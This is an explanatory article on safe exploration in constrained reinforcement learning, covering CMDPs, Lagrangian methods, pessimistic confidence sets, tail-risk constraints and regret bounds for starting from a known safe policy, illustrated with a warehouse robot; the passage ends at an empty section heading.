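# Extending Safe Policies During Online Reinforcement Learning Under Constraints

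## What extending a safe policy means

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Most agents learn in simulators, where a crash harms nobody. Extending a safe policy is harder because the agent, which already behaves acceptably, must keep learning in the environment where it operates and stay within a stated safety limit the whole time.

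*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) contrasts two ways of training a policy. Engineers can train it offline, in a simulator or on a large recorded dataset, and install it when it is ready. They can also train it while the agent is in use, which is hard to avoid when no simulator is accurate enough. Fine-tuning a simulator-trained policy on the real machine counts as training in use, because the agent will meet situations outside the region that its makers know to be safe.

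### Rewards, costs and the budget

At each step the agent is in a *state* and takes an *action*. For a robot, the state might be its position, speed and surroundings, and an action might be a steering command. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks the action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The environment's *dynamics* determine which state comes next. Each step also yields a number called the *reward* and, in safety work, a second number called the *cost*, which measures harm or the risk of it. An *episode* is a run of T steps between resets.

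For example, a warehouse robot might carry bins to packing stations, with each delivery round as one episode. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every bin it delivers and incurs a cost of 1 for every near-collision, defined as passing within half a metre of a person or another vehicle. The warehouse allows an average of 25 near-collisions per round, and the robot's current policy averages 18.

The standard formal version of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost:

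$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The task is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

where d is the cost budget, 25 for the robot. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over chance events, so a policy that averages 24 satisfies the constraint even if some rounds reach 30.

A simpler design would drop the constraint and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every near-collision. Ray, Achiam and Amodei give two reasons against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to "at most 25". If it is too small, the robot learns to drive dangerously, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy still places no limit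 on what happens during training. They also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building or carrying. This matters for an agent whose job will change. They acknowledge that somebody still has to write the cost function. If the warehouse leaves forklifts out of it, the robot can graze them any number of times without exceeding the limit.

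### Safe at the end and safe in every episode

Suppose the robot's average cost over successive stages of training runs 18, 60, 45, 30, 24. The final policy meets the budget. Three of the policies that the robot used on the way did not, and the people in the aisles were there for those too. "The trained policy is safe" and "every policy used in training is safe" are different guarantees. If $\pi_n$ is the policy that the agent runs in episode n, the stronger one is

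$$J_c(\pi_n)\le d\quad\text{for every } n$$

Yang and colleagues use this requirement to distinguish safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general. Many CMDP algorithms do not meet it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) lists several that ensure safety only at convergence.

The most widely used of these algorithms is the Lagrangian method, also called primal-dual. It turns the constraint into a penalty whose size the algorithm adjusts as it goes. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the policy is trained to maximise

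$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

and after each round of training the multiplier moves by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\}$$

where α is a small step size. With α = 0.01, a policy that costs 45 raises λ by 0.2, and one that costs 15 lowers it by 0.1. Apart from the floor at zero, λ is its starting value plus α times the sum of all past excesses over the budget. The penalty therefore grows only after violations have occurred.

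This is a problem for an agent that starts out safe. The robot's cost of 18 is under budget, so λ falls to zero or stays there, and the updates aim for more deliveries with no penalty on near-collisions until the average cost passes 25. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that even if λ starts at its ideal value, it can drift away because each update only partly optimises the policy. They also note that convergence proofs for the method have relied on changing λ more slowly than the policy, which can allow many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. The penalty then tends to overshoot. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting cycle, in which the policy alternates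 during training between violating the constraint and being too cautious.

The size of the violations depends heavily on the task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, paired the Lagrangian method with PPO, a common learning algorithm, and measured costs over the whole of training with a budget of 25. On five tasks with simulated cars, the average cost ranged from about 34 to 84. On the worst of these, where a car must press the right button among hazards, 90% of training episodes went over budget. On four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, the averages stayed between 0.6 and 17, perhaps because a robot that has not yet learned to walk meets few hazards. Still, 14% of episodes went over budget on one of these tasks. These runs did not begin from a safe policy, so the car figures probably overstate the violations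 that would occur if they had. A better-designed multiplier update in the same experiments lowered the average cost on the button task from 84 to 34, which is still over budget.

Theory can promise more about the final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a primal-dual algorithm that, with high probability, returns a policy within ε of the best reward and with zero violation, after a number of episodes of order

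$$\frac{S A H^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here S and A count the states and actions, H is the episode length, and ζ is the safety margin, the gap between the budget and the cost of a policy known to be safe. The zero applies to the policy that comes out at the end. While the algorithm is learning, the paper's promise is bounded violation. Nor is the primal-dual idea tied for ever to late correction: Ilnura Usmanova and Kfir Levy published a variant in 2025 that aims to keep every intermediate policy within the constraint. The standard update does not.

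### Three meanings of extension

Researchers use "extension" and "expansion" for three different things, and a guarantee for one of them does not carry over to the others.

*Set enlargement* adds to the policies that the agent may use. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts with a small set of policies that satisfy the constraint and admits more as data arrive. The warehouse robot's present route is in the set from the start. A shorter route is added once the data show, with a stated probability, that its average cost is at most 25. The set grows because the robot has better evidence, not because the warehouse or the budget has changed.

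*Policy addition* changes how the learner is built. Engineers freeze the existing network, train a second one beside it, and use a selection rule to choose between their proposed actions. The technique's original name is policy expansion, which is easily confused with set enlargement. FOSP, a method for fine-tuning safe robot policies online, uses it. Adding a second network does not by itself guarantee safety, because that network can propose actions the frozen one would never have taken.

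Extending a policy can also mean *carrying it to new conditions*, where the problem itself changes. The warehouse might resurface its floor, give the robot a new job, or cut the budget from 25 to 15. In the last case, a policy that averages 18 becomes unsafe although the robot drives exactly as before. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) tested a change of physics by training starting policies under altered dynamics on five simulated tasks, then continuing the learning under the true dynamics. They also moved a policy from a simulator to a remote-controlled race car. In these tests the mismatch was in place before online learning began, which is an easier situation than a floor that keeps getting more slippery.

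### Confidence sets, optimism and pessimism

To keep every episode within budget, the agent has to judge a policy before running it. That takes a model of the dynamics. Suppose the next state is

$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)+w_t$$

where $w_t$ is random noise and f is a fixed function that nobody knows exactly. From the data up to episode n, the learner fits a best estimate $\mu_n$ of f and a measure of uncertainty $\sigma_n$, which is large where data are scarce. The *confidence set* contains every model that stays close enough to the estimate:

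$$\mathcal{F}_n=\{\tilde f:\ |\tilde f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{for all } s,a\}$$

The factor $\beta_n$ must make the band wide enough to contain the true f in all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, that probability is at least 95%.

*Pessimism* means judging a policy's cost by the worst model in the set. The agent may run π only if

$$\max_{\tilde f\in\mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi,\tilde f)\le d$$

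where $J_c(\pi,\tilde f)$ is the expected cost of π if $\tilde f$ were the true dynamics. Whenever the true dynamics are in the set, the real cost cannot exceed this maximum. The policies that pass form the *certified safe set*. *Optimism* applies the opposite rule to reward: the learner ranks policies by the best reward that any model in the set allows, so that promising but untested ones get a trial.

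In the warehouse, suppose that three models of the robot's grip on a new floor coating are plausible, and that a shortcut across the coating would cause 19, 23 or 31 near-collisions depending on which model is correct. The pessimistic estimate is 31, so the robot may not take the shortcut, even if the true number is 23. Once data rule out the slipperiest model, the estimate drops to 23 and the robot may take the shortcut. Real confidence sets contain infinitely many models, and finding the worst one is generally intractable, so practical algorithms approximate it. For instance, Vignola and colleagues draw a finite number of models and require the policy to satisfy the constraint in all of them.

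As and colleagues measured the effect of pessimism in two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Their pessimistic algorithm incurred no cost over ten episodes of exploration, while a version that planned with the best estimate $\mu_n$ alone did. The pessimistic algorithm also ended with a lower reward.

### Enlarging the safe set as a third activity

Ordinary reinforcement learning balances exploration, which is trying uncertain options to learn about them, against exploitation, which is using what already works. An optimistic agent does both by running the policy with the highest best-case reward. Either the policy earns that reward, or the new data correct the model.

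A safety limit breaks this arrangement, because the agent can only choose among certified policies. Suppose the shortcut would deliver 24 bins a round and the best certified route delivers 16. The robot could learn about the grip by taking a slow detour over a patch of the same coating in an empty corner, with 12 near-collisions. The detour is certified, but it delivers 10 bins under every model in the set, so an optimistic learner has no reason to pick it. The learner takes the 16-bin route every round, never learns how slippery the coating is, and never gets permission to use the shortcut.

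The missing activity is enlarging the set of policies certified as safe, which means collecting data that would certify more policies, even where the reward is poor. As and colleagues devote a separate phase to this, in which the agent ignores the task reward and seeks out the transitions with the highest model uncertainty. Wendl and colleagues object that an agent may perform arbitrarily badly during such a phase. Their algorithm, SOOPER, instead adds a bonus for uncertainty to the task reward, so that the agent enlarges the set while performing the task. SOOPER hands control to a conservative policy when the agent risks exceeding its budget.

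A larger safe region yields data from more places, the added data shrink the confidence set, and a smaller confidence set certifies a larger region. Yang and colleagues prove that this loop needs some assumption of continuity, under which data from inside the region narrow down what can happen outside it. If the coating on the shortcut behaved unlike any floor the robot could safely reach, no number of careful rounds would certify the shortcut. With continuity, the loop runs until the region and the model can no longer improve each other, whether or not it has reached the best policy.

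As and colleagues prove that their agent comes close to the best policy reachable by enlarging its starting set a given number of times. That policy may not be the best safe policy overall. Wendl and colleagues prove convergence to the best safe policy, but they assume a starting policy whose expected future cost from every state is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

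## Choosing what the guarantee must cover

The warehouse limits near-collisions to an average of 25 per delivery round. Its managers could instead have required that at most one round in a hundred include a collision with a person, or that the robot never enter the battery-charging room. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common forms of constraint, some of which limit an expected value while others must hold with probability 1. Stricter forms usually reduce reward, so the choice should depend on the harm being prevented.

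### Average cost and the worst episodes

An expected-cost limit suits harms that accumulate, such as tyre wear or an electricity bill, but is a poor fit when one bad episode does lasting damage. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. If the car's energy use per trip averages just under a full battery, the car will still run flat on many trips.

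Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example of 100 episodes, of which 90 have zero cost and 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean cost is 10, well under the budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. They therefore also report the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is 100 here.

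This measure was applied to five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25. In all nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes averaged at least 110. Eight of the nine also exceeded the budget on average, so an ordinary evaluation would have caught them. The ninth was constrained policy optimization (CPO) on one task, where its policies averaged 19 over all episodes but 139 over the worst tenth. Those policies earned only about a ninth of the best policies' reward.

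An expected-cost limit does not prevent a catastrophe in a single episode. Suppose the warehouse scores a collision with a person as 2,000 near-collisions. A policy that hits someone in one round out of a hundred and otherwise makes no mistakes has an expected cost of 20, which is within budget. Raising the score to 25,000 would limit collisions to one round in a thousand, but no finite score would rule them out.

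One alternative is a value-at-risk constraint, which limits how often an episode goes over budget. Requiring the worst 10% of episodes to average at most 25 is stricter, because it ensures that no more than 10% exceed 25 and also limits by how much. Both constraints are hard to train on when the tolerated frequency is low, since at 1% a batch of 100 episodes contains about one violation. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the usual estimators, which count violations or average the worst episodes, fail at such low frequencies. *BCPPO* (2026) describes a related problem, that rare events leave very little data for estimating the costs of some actions.

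A tail limit may also require giving up too much reward. On a navigation task crowded with hazards, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint. All four pushed the reward towards zero, and the worst tenth of episodes still averaged more than about 130. On two simulated locomotion tasks with a speed limit, several methods, including an ordinary Lagrangian method with a lower internal budget, brought the tail within budget and kept the reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. An agent in a warehouse with people in every aisle may not be able to do so.

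### The chance of any violation

With a collision, what matters most is whether it happens at all. The natural limit is then on the probability that an episode contains any forbidden state. If $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of allowed states and p the tolerated chance of failure, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(s_t\in S_{\text{safe}}\ \text{for every step } t\big)\ge 1-p$$

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a strict enough cost limit implies this requirement. If every step in a forbidden state has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is at least as large as the probability of entering such a state, so a limit of 0.01 ensures that p is at most 1%. The reverse does not hold, because a robot that enters the charging room in one round out of a hundred and stays for 50 steps has a 1% chance of violation but an expected cost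 of 0.5. Mestres and colleagues used the cost version to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, because training directly on the probability tended to stall.

A small chance per episode grows over a working life. If each round carries an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one is

$$0.99^{1000}\approx 0.00004$$

or about 0.004%, and the warehouse should expect around ten failures. To have a 95% chance of 1,000 clean rounds, it needs a failure rate of about 0.005% per round, or one in 20,000. The number of rounds the robot will run therefore belongs in the specification, and a statistical test could confirm so low a rate only over tens of thousands of rounds.

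The strictest guarantee is that the system never enters a forbidden state, even during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as applications. This guarantee requires assuming a limit on how large a disturbance can be. Wendl and colleagues assume Gaussian noise in their proofs. Under that assumption, disturbances of any size are possible, so no policy can stay out of a forbidden region with certainty.

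The car's battery needs this strictness for a total, because energy use must stay below capacity on every trip. Wachi and colleagues show that limiting a total is equivalent to requiring each step to use no more than what remains of the budget, which the agent can check as it goes. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, study a fixed limit per step, where staying well under the limit at one step does not allow the agent to exceed it at another. That would suit a motor that overheats above a certain current, however lightly it ran a minute earlier. Their limit applies to the mean cost of an action in a given state, so the actual cost of a single step can still exceed it.

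The available software narrows the choice. When Wachi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, the widely used open-source libraries mostly implemented methods that limit total cost. These methods typically aimed for safety only after convergence, whereas methods that guaranteed safety during training typically used per-step limits.

### Safe now and safe from here on

Consider a robot one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 2 metres per second. It is not touching the wall, so its current state breaks no rule. If its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1.5 metres per second every second, its stopping distance is

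$$\frac{v^2}{2b}=\frac{2^2}{2\times 1.5}\approx 1.33\ \text{metres}$$

where v is the speed and b the braking rate. No amount of braking will now prevent a crash.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes these ideas using two sets. The *safe set* contains the states that satisfy the constraints now. The *feasible set* of a policy contains the states from which that policy will keep satisfying them, and it is usually smaller. With full braking, the robot can stop within a metre from speeds up to about 1.7 metres per second.

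The feasible set depends on the policy as well as the machine. At 1.5 metres per second, a policy that brakes as hard as possible stops the robot in 0.75 metres. A gentler policy that slows it by 1 metre per second every second needs 1.125 metres and hits the wall. An update that makes the robot brake more gently can therefore turn a persistently safe state into one that leads to a crash.

For a problem with finitely many states and steps, Zuo and colleagues define the persistently safe states by working backwards from the end of the episode. At each step, an action counts as safe only if its cost is within the limit and every state it might lead to has a safe action. A state with no safe action is excluded, which may make actions one step earlier unsafe. The robot at 2 metres per second is excluded because every braking option leads to a state that has already been excluded.

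This rule is severe when outcomes are random, since one very unlikely path to a crash is enough to disqualify an action. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a probability:

$$\phi^{\pi}(s)=\Pr\big(\pi\ \text{ever reaches a forbidden state, starting from } s\big)$$

The function φ equals 1 in a forbidden state, and elsewhere it is the average of its values over the possible next states, so an agent can learn it step by step. Suppose one stop in 200 happens on spilt oil, which halves the braking rate. The robot, braking fully from 1.5 metres per second, then needs 1.5 metres to stop on oil, and φ is 0.005. Requiring φ = 0 would rule out this state. In many random environments it would rule out a large share of all states, so Ganai and colleagues consider that definition impractical.

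The distinction matters for training because an agent that incurs a cost only at the moment of impact receives it too late to brake. Hao and colleagues tested policies on a simulated emergency-braking task from 15 starting states. Three of the four standard constrained methods produced a policy that failed to stop in time from at least one state. The fourth, CPO, always stopped in time, but its task cost averaged 39% above the optimum. Their proposed method, a cone-constrained update guided by a learned estimate of future risk, also always stopped in time, and its task cost was within about 1% of the optimum.

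### Adding up violations over training

Theoretical work often reports the violation summed over all N episodes of training. The sum depends on whether safe episodes count as credit. *Net violation* lets them offset unsafe ones, and *positive violation* does not:

$$V_{\text{net}}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_c(\pi_n)-d\big),\qquad V_{+}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\{0,\;J_c(\pi_n)-d\}$$

Suppose the policies' expected costs alternate between 0 and 50 over ten episodes, and the budget is 25. Five episodes are 25 under budget and five are 25 over, so the net violation is 0 and the positive violation is 5 × 25 = 125. Papers also call the net and positive violations soft and hard, as *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) does, or weak and strong.

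Caution in the third round does not help the people the robot nearly hit in the second. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, also reject letting safe rounds offset unsafe ones, as unsafe in practice. Theoretical work commonly uses net violation because the Lagrangian multiplier follows the same sum, so proving that the multiplier stays bounded also bounds the net violation. Policies that alternate between 0 and 50 return the multiplier to the same value every two rounds.

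Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, using a small random environment with five states and five actions. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept swinging in and out of violation, while a version with an added damping term settled. They prove that the damped version's positive violation grows no faster than about $N^{0.93}$, so the share of episodes that exceed the budget by any fixed amount shrinks towards zero. A bound on net violation cannot ensure this. But the proven rate is very slow. Halving the bound on that share takes about 20,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many at the $\sqrt{N}$ rate that methods based on linear programming achieve. In the simulations, the damped algorithm did better than its bound.

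Even positive violation uses each policy's expected cost, not the actual cost of an episode. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*. Suppose a policy's average cost is exactly at the limit of 25, with half its rounds costing 20 and half costing 30. Counting actual costs would add 5 to the total violation in every round that costs 30, so the total would keep growing even though the policy satisfies the constraint. The drawback of using expected cost is that a disastrous round can still occur when positive violation is zero.

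Zero positive violation means that $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ in every episode. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent with no prior knowledge cannot achieve this, because it can only learn that an action is unsafe by trying it. Algorithms that achieve it start from a policy known to be safe.

### What a probability of 1 − δ promises

Even when an agent starts from a safe policy, it learns from finite data, so its guarantees hold only with some probability. For SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode of learning. If the confidence set fails to contain the true dynamics at some point, which happens with probability at most δ, the guarantee does not apply to any episode.

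A δ of 0.05 therefore means that if 100 warehouses ran the method independently, we would expect at least 95 of them to keep every policy within budget. It does not mean that 5% of rounds go wrong. In the remaining warehouses, many policies might exceed the budget. Even when every policy is within budget, chance events within a round can still cause collisions. If the guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, every policy has at most a 1% chance of a collision per round, ten collisions in 1,000 rounds would be compatible with it.

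It also matters whether δ covers the whole of learning or a single update. In the theorem of Mestres and colleagues, every policy update relies on fresh estimates that may be wrong, and the confidence after K updates is 1 − Kδ. With δ = 0.001, that is 90% after 100 updates and zero after 1,000. The number of trial episodes needed per update grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.00005, which gives 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, takes at most 2.6 times as many trials.

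The theorem also allows the constraint to be exceeded by a small amount that depends on estimation error, so engineers who want the stated limit to hold need to train against a tighter one. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used fewer trials than the theorem requires and that they have no tight bound on the bias of their estimates. The theorem's probability does not apply to the low violation rates they measured on the humanoid and drone tasks.

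## Starting from a policy known to be safe

Before its first round, the warehouse robot has no data. Its confidence set includes models in which every route causes a near-collision at every step, so the pessimistic estimate for every policy is the worst possible cost. No policy passes the test, so the robot cannot leave its bay until someone certifies a first policy by other means.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 result by Martino Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can reliably stay within its constraints and also learn to perform well. This holds even in problems with a single state, where the agent only has to choose between a few actions.

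An agent that starts with a safe policy may still be unable to explore beyond it. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) considers agents whose every action must be safe. Suppose that for each untried action, some model fits everything the agent could ever learn from its safe actions but makes the untried action unsafe. The agent can then never try anything new, and it loses at least a fixed amount of reward in every round. The continuity assumption described earlier is one way to avoid this problem. Another is to limit average cost instead of requiring every action to be safe, because a policy that stays well below the budget leaves room to try an untested action occasionally.

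### Where the first safe policy comes from

The simplest safe starting policy is a controller that engineers write by hand. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues point out that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. The warehouse robot could stay parked, or creep along and stop whenever its sensors detect something within two metres. Engineers can check such rules by calculation, as long as the sensors and brakes work as specified and stopping is safe. Stopping is often unsafe, for example when a robot blocks a busy aisle or a drone falls because it does nothing.

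Records of earlier rounds are another source, but they may cover too little of what the best policy does. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, measure this shortfall with a number, C*. Roughly, for each action in each state, divide the share of time the best policy spends on it by its share of the records; C* is the largest result. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in an aisle that supplies 0.5% of the records, C* is at least 20. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to C*, and they prove that no method can avoid this. If the records contain nothing from that aisle, C* is infinite and no amount of data guarantees a near-best policy.

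Their method can return a policy with zero violation, but only if some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. They prove that this condition is necessary for any offline method. The records must also describe the present environment. If the logs predate the resurfacing of the warehouse floor, the method could certify a policy that now causes skidding.

With a simulator, engineers can test a policy as often as they like, but they need a limit on the simulator's error. Let η be the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the simulated and the real probabilities of the next state. If a round has H steps and each costs at most 1, a standard inequality, which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* sets out for rewards, gives

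$$|J_c(\pi)-\hat J_c(\pi)|\le H^2\eta$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the simulated cost. One factor of H appears because an error can occur at any step, and the other because a single error can affect the cost of the whole round. For a round of 100 steps, a simulated cost of 18 guarantees a real cost of at most 25 only if η is at most 0.0007. This is a worst case, and most errors do far less harm. But confirming any such limit takes real trials in every kind of state, and a simulator with no oil spills can be badly wrong wherever there is oil.

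A person could also drive the robot by remote control while it learns to copy. This works if the driver is safe and the copy is accurate, but small errors accumulate. Suppose the driver averages 18 near-collisions per round and the copy chooses a different action at one step in a thousand. The copy then departs from the driver's behaviour in about 10% of 100-step rounds. Each of those rounds could have as many as 100 near-collisions, so the average could rise by almost 10, which is enough to exceed the budget. Recovery is also harder to learn from good drivers, because they rarely get into trouble and so rarely show how to get out of it.

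The algorithms below need a starting policy and a figure for its cost, whatever the policy's source. Some proofs assume that the learner knows the cost exactly, while others need only an upper bound, which engineers can check with supervised test rounds. SOOPER also needs a starting policy that can take over in the middle of a round.

### What the safety margin buys

Suppose the known policy costs 15, and all that anyone can say about a new one is that it costs at most 65. Before each round, the robot tosses a weighted coin to choose between them, then follows the chosen policy to the end. If it picks the new policy with probability p, the expected cost is at most

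$$(1-p)\times 15+p\times 65$$

which stays within the budget of 25 as long as p is at most 20%. In general, for a safe policy with cost $c_0$ and an untested one with cost at most w,

$$p=\frac{d-c_0}{w-c_0}$$

The numerator is the safety margin. If the safe policy has a cost of 23 instead of 15, the margin shrinks from 10 to 2, and the share falls to 2/42, or about 5%. Collecting 100 rounds of data on the new policy would then take about 2,100 rounds instead of 500.

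Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues use this rule in an algorithm called S-OPS. At first, w is the worst cost a round could have. With 100 steps per round and a margin of 10, the robot can try something unknown in about 12% of rounds. Once data lower w to 45, it can do so in a third of rounds, and when w reaches 25, it no longer needs to flip the coin.

The coin flip keeps only the average cost within budget. One round in five may still run a policy that costs 65, so a warehouse that limits the average cost of its worst 10% of rounds to 25 could not use this method. The rule is also sensitive to errors in $c_0$. If the supposedly safe policy really costs 18, running the new one in 20% of rounds could raise the average to 27.4.

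The safest policies tend to earn little reward, so a larger margin is not always better. If the safe policy is to stay parked, a robot following it causes no near-collisions and has a margin of 25. The robot could then try the new policy in 38% of rounds, but it would deliver nothing in the other 62%.

### Zero violation and its price

Theorists measure what safety costs by the *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with always running the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Over N episodes it is

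$$R_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_n)\big)$$

where π* is that best policy. An agent that never improves loses the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to N. A regret that grows as √N means that the agent is learning. Four times as many episodes only double the total loss, and the average loss per episode halves.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an agent can achieve √N regret with zero violation, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs satisfies the constraint. They assume finitely many states and actions, dynamics and costs that stay the same across episodes, and a known policy whose cost is strictly below the budget.

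OptPess-LP estimates the cost of each action in each state and adds a penalty that shrinks as the agent gathers data. At first the penalties are so large that even the known policy's penalised cost exceeds the budget. The agent runs that policy anyway, because it is already known to be safe, until its penalised cost drops below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. For a policy that costs 15 under a budget of 25, the midpoint is 20. After that, the agent runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose penalised cost is within budget.

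In *DOPE*, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found that OptPess-LP stays with the known policy for a very long time in practice. Their algorithm, also called DOPE, is optimistic about the dynamics as well as the reward, which encourages exploration. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* then introduced DOPE+, which uses smaller penalties. The paper also fixed a minor flaw in DOPE's proof, which assumed that penalties never grow, though they sometimes can. The table shows how the regret bounds grow, leaving out logarithms and terms that do not increase with N. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ζ is the margin of the known policy.

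| Algorithm | Regret bound | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $\frac{H^3}{\zeta}\sqrt{S^3AN}$ | 0 |
| DOPE | $\frac{H^3}{\zeta}\sqrt{S^2AN}$ | 0 |
| DOPE+ | $\frac{H^{2.5}}{\zeta}\sqrt{S^2AN}$ | 0 |

With 100 states, DOPE's bound is a tenth of OptPess-LP's, and with 100 steps per episode, DOPE+'s bound is a tenth of DOPE's. All three bounds are inversely proportional to the margin, so they are five times as large with a margin of 2 as with a margin of 10.

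The margin matters even more at the start. DOPE runs only the known policy for a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{S^2AH^4}{\zeta^2}$$

so cutting the margin from 10 to 2 makes this opening phase 25 times as long. One of the test problems that Bura and colleagues used was a media player with a 20-packet buffer and a choice between fast and slow service. It has 21 states, two actions, ten steps per episode and a margin of 4. Without its constants and logarithms, the formula gives about 550,000 opening episodes. A robot that made 50 rounds a day would need 30 years to complete them, and its environment has far more than 21 states.

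In those simulations, DOPE and OptPess-LP never violated the constraint, while an algorithm that was optimistic about costs violated it heavily. DOPE's regret reached √N growth much sooner than OptPess-LP's. Bura and colleagues also varied the known policy and found somewhat lower regret with less cautious policies, despite their smaller safety margins. The theory gives only upper bounds on regret, so it is consistent with this result. A less cautious policy probably earns more reward during the opening phase.

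Some dependence on the margin ζ is unavoidable. Suppose the budget is 25 and the best policy has a cost of exactly 25, but the data so far show only that its cost is at most 26. To be sure of staying within budget, the robot must run a safe policy in 1 round out of 11 if that policy's cost is 15, and in 1 round out of 3 if its cost is 23. The uncertainty shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the share of rounds given to the safe policy shrinks as 1/(ζ√N), and the lost reward over N rounds adds up to about √N/ζ.

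Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues formalized this as a lower bound. Any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$ must have regret of order $\sqrt{N}/\zeta_{\max}$ in some environment, where $\zeta_{\max}$ is the largest margin that any policy has in that environment. Their proof compares two environments that the agent can hardly tell apart.

That left a gap, because the algorithms' regret depended on ζ, the margin of whatever policy the engineers supplied, and $\zeta_{\max}$ can be much larger. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, closed it with an algorithm called MA-OPS, which first looks for a safer policy to start from. It picks the policy with the largest margin under the most favourable model, then computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's margin. Until the pessimistic estimate reaches half the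 optimistic one, the agent mixes the candidate with the known policy by the coin-toss rule, and it revises its choice as data arrive. The new policy then replaces the old one as the safe choice in the coin toss. The resulting regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\zeta_{\max}}+\frac{1}{\zeta\,\zeta_{\max}}$$

with zero violation throughout, and they prove that no safe algorithm can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors. The second term is the one-off price of the search. Finding a policy with margin $\zeta_{\max}$ takes about $1/\zeta_{\max}^2$ exploratory rounds, but a small starting margin allows such rounds only about $\zeta/\zeta_{\max}$ of the time. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives $1/(\zeta\,\zeta_{\max})$.

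If the engineers supply a policy with a cost of 23 and the safest possible policy has a cost of 15, the search makes the part of the bound that grows with N five times smaller. For a robot that will work for years, a weak first policy therefore matters less than the earlier bounds suggested. The result holds even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, but the dynamics and the distribution of costs must stay fixed.

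### Starting without a known safe policy

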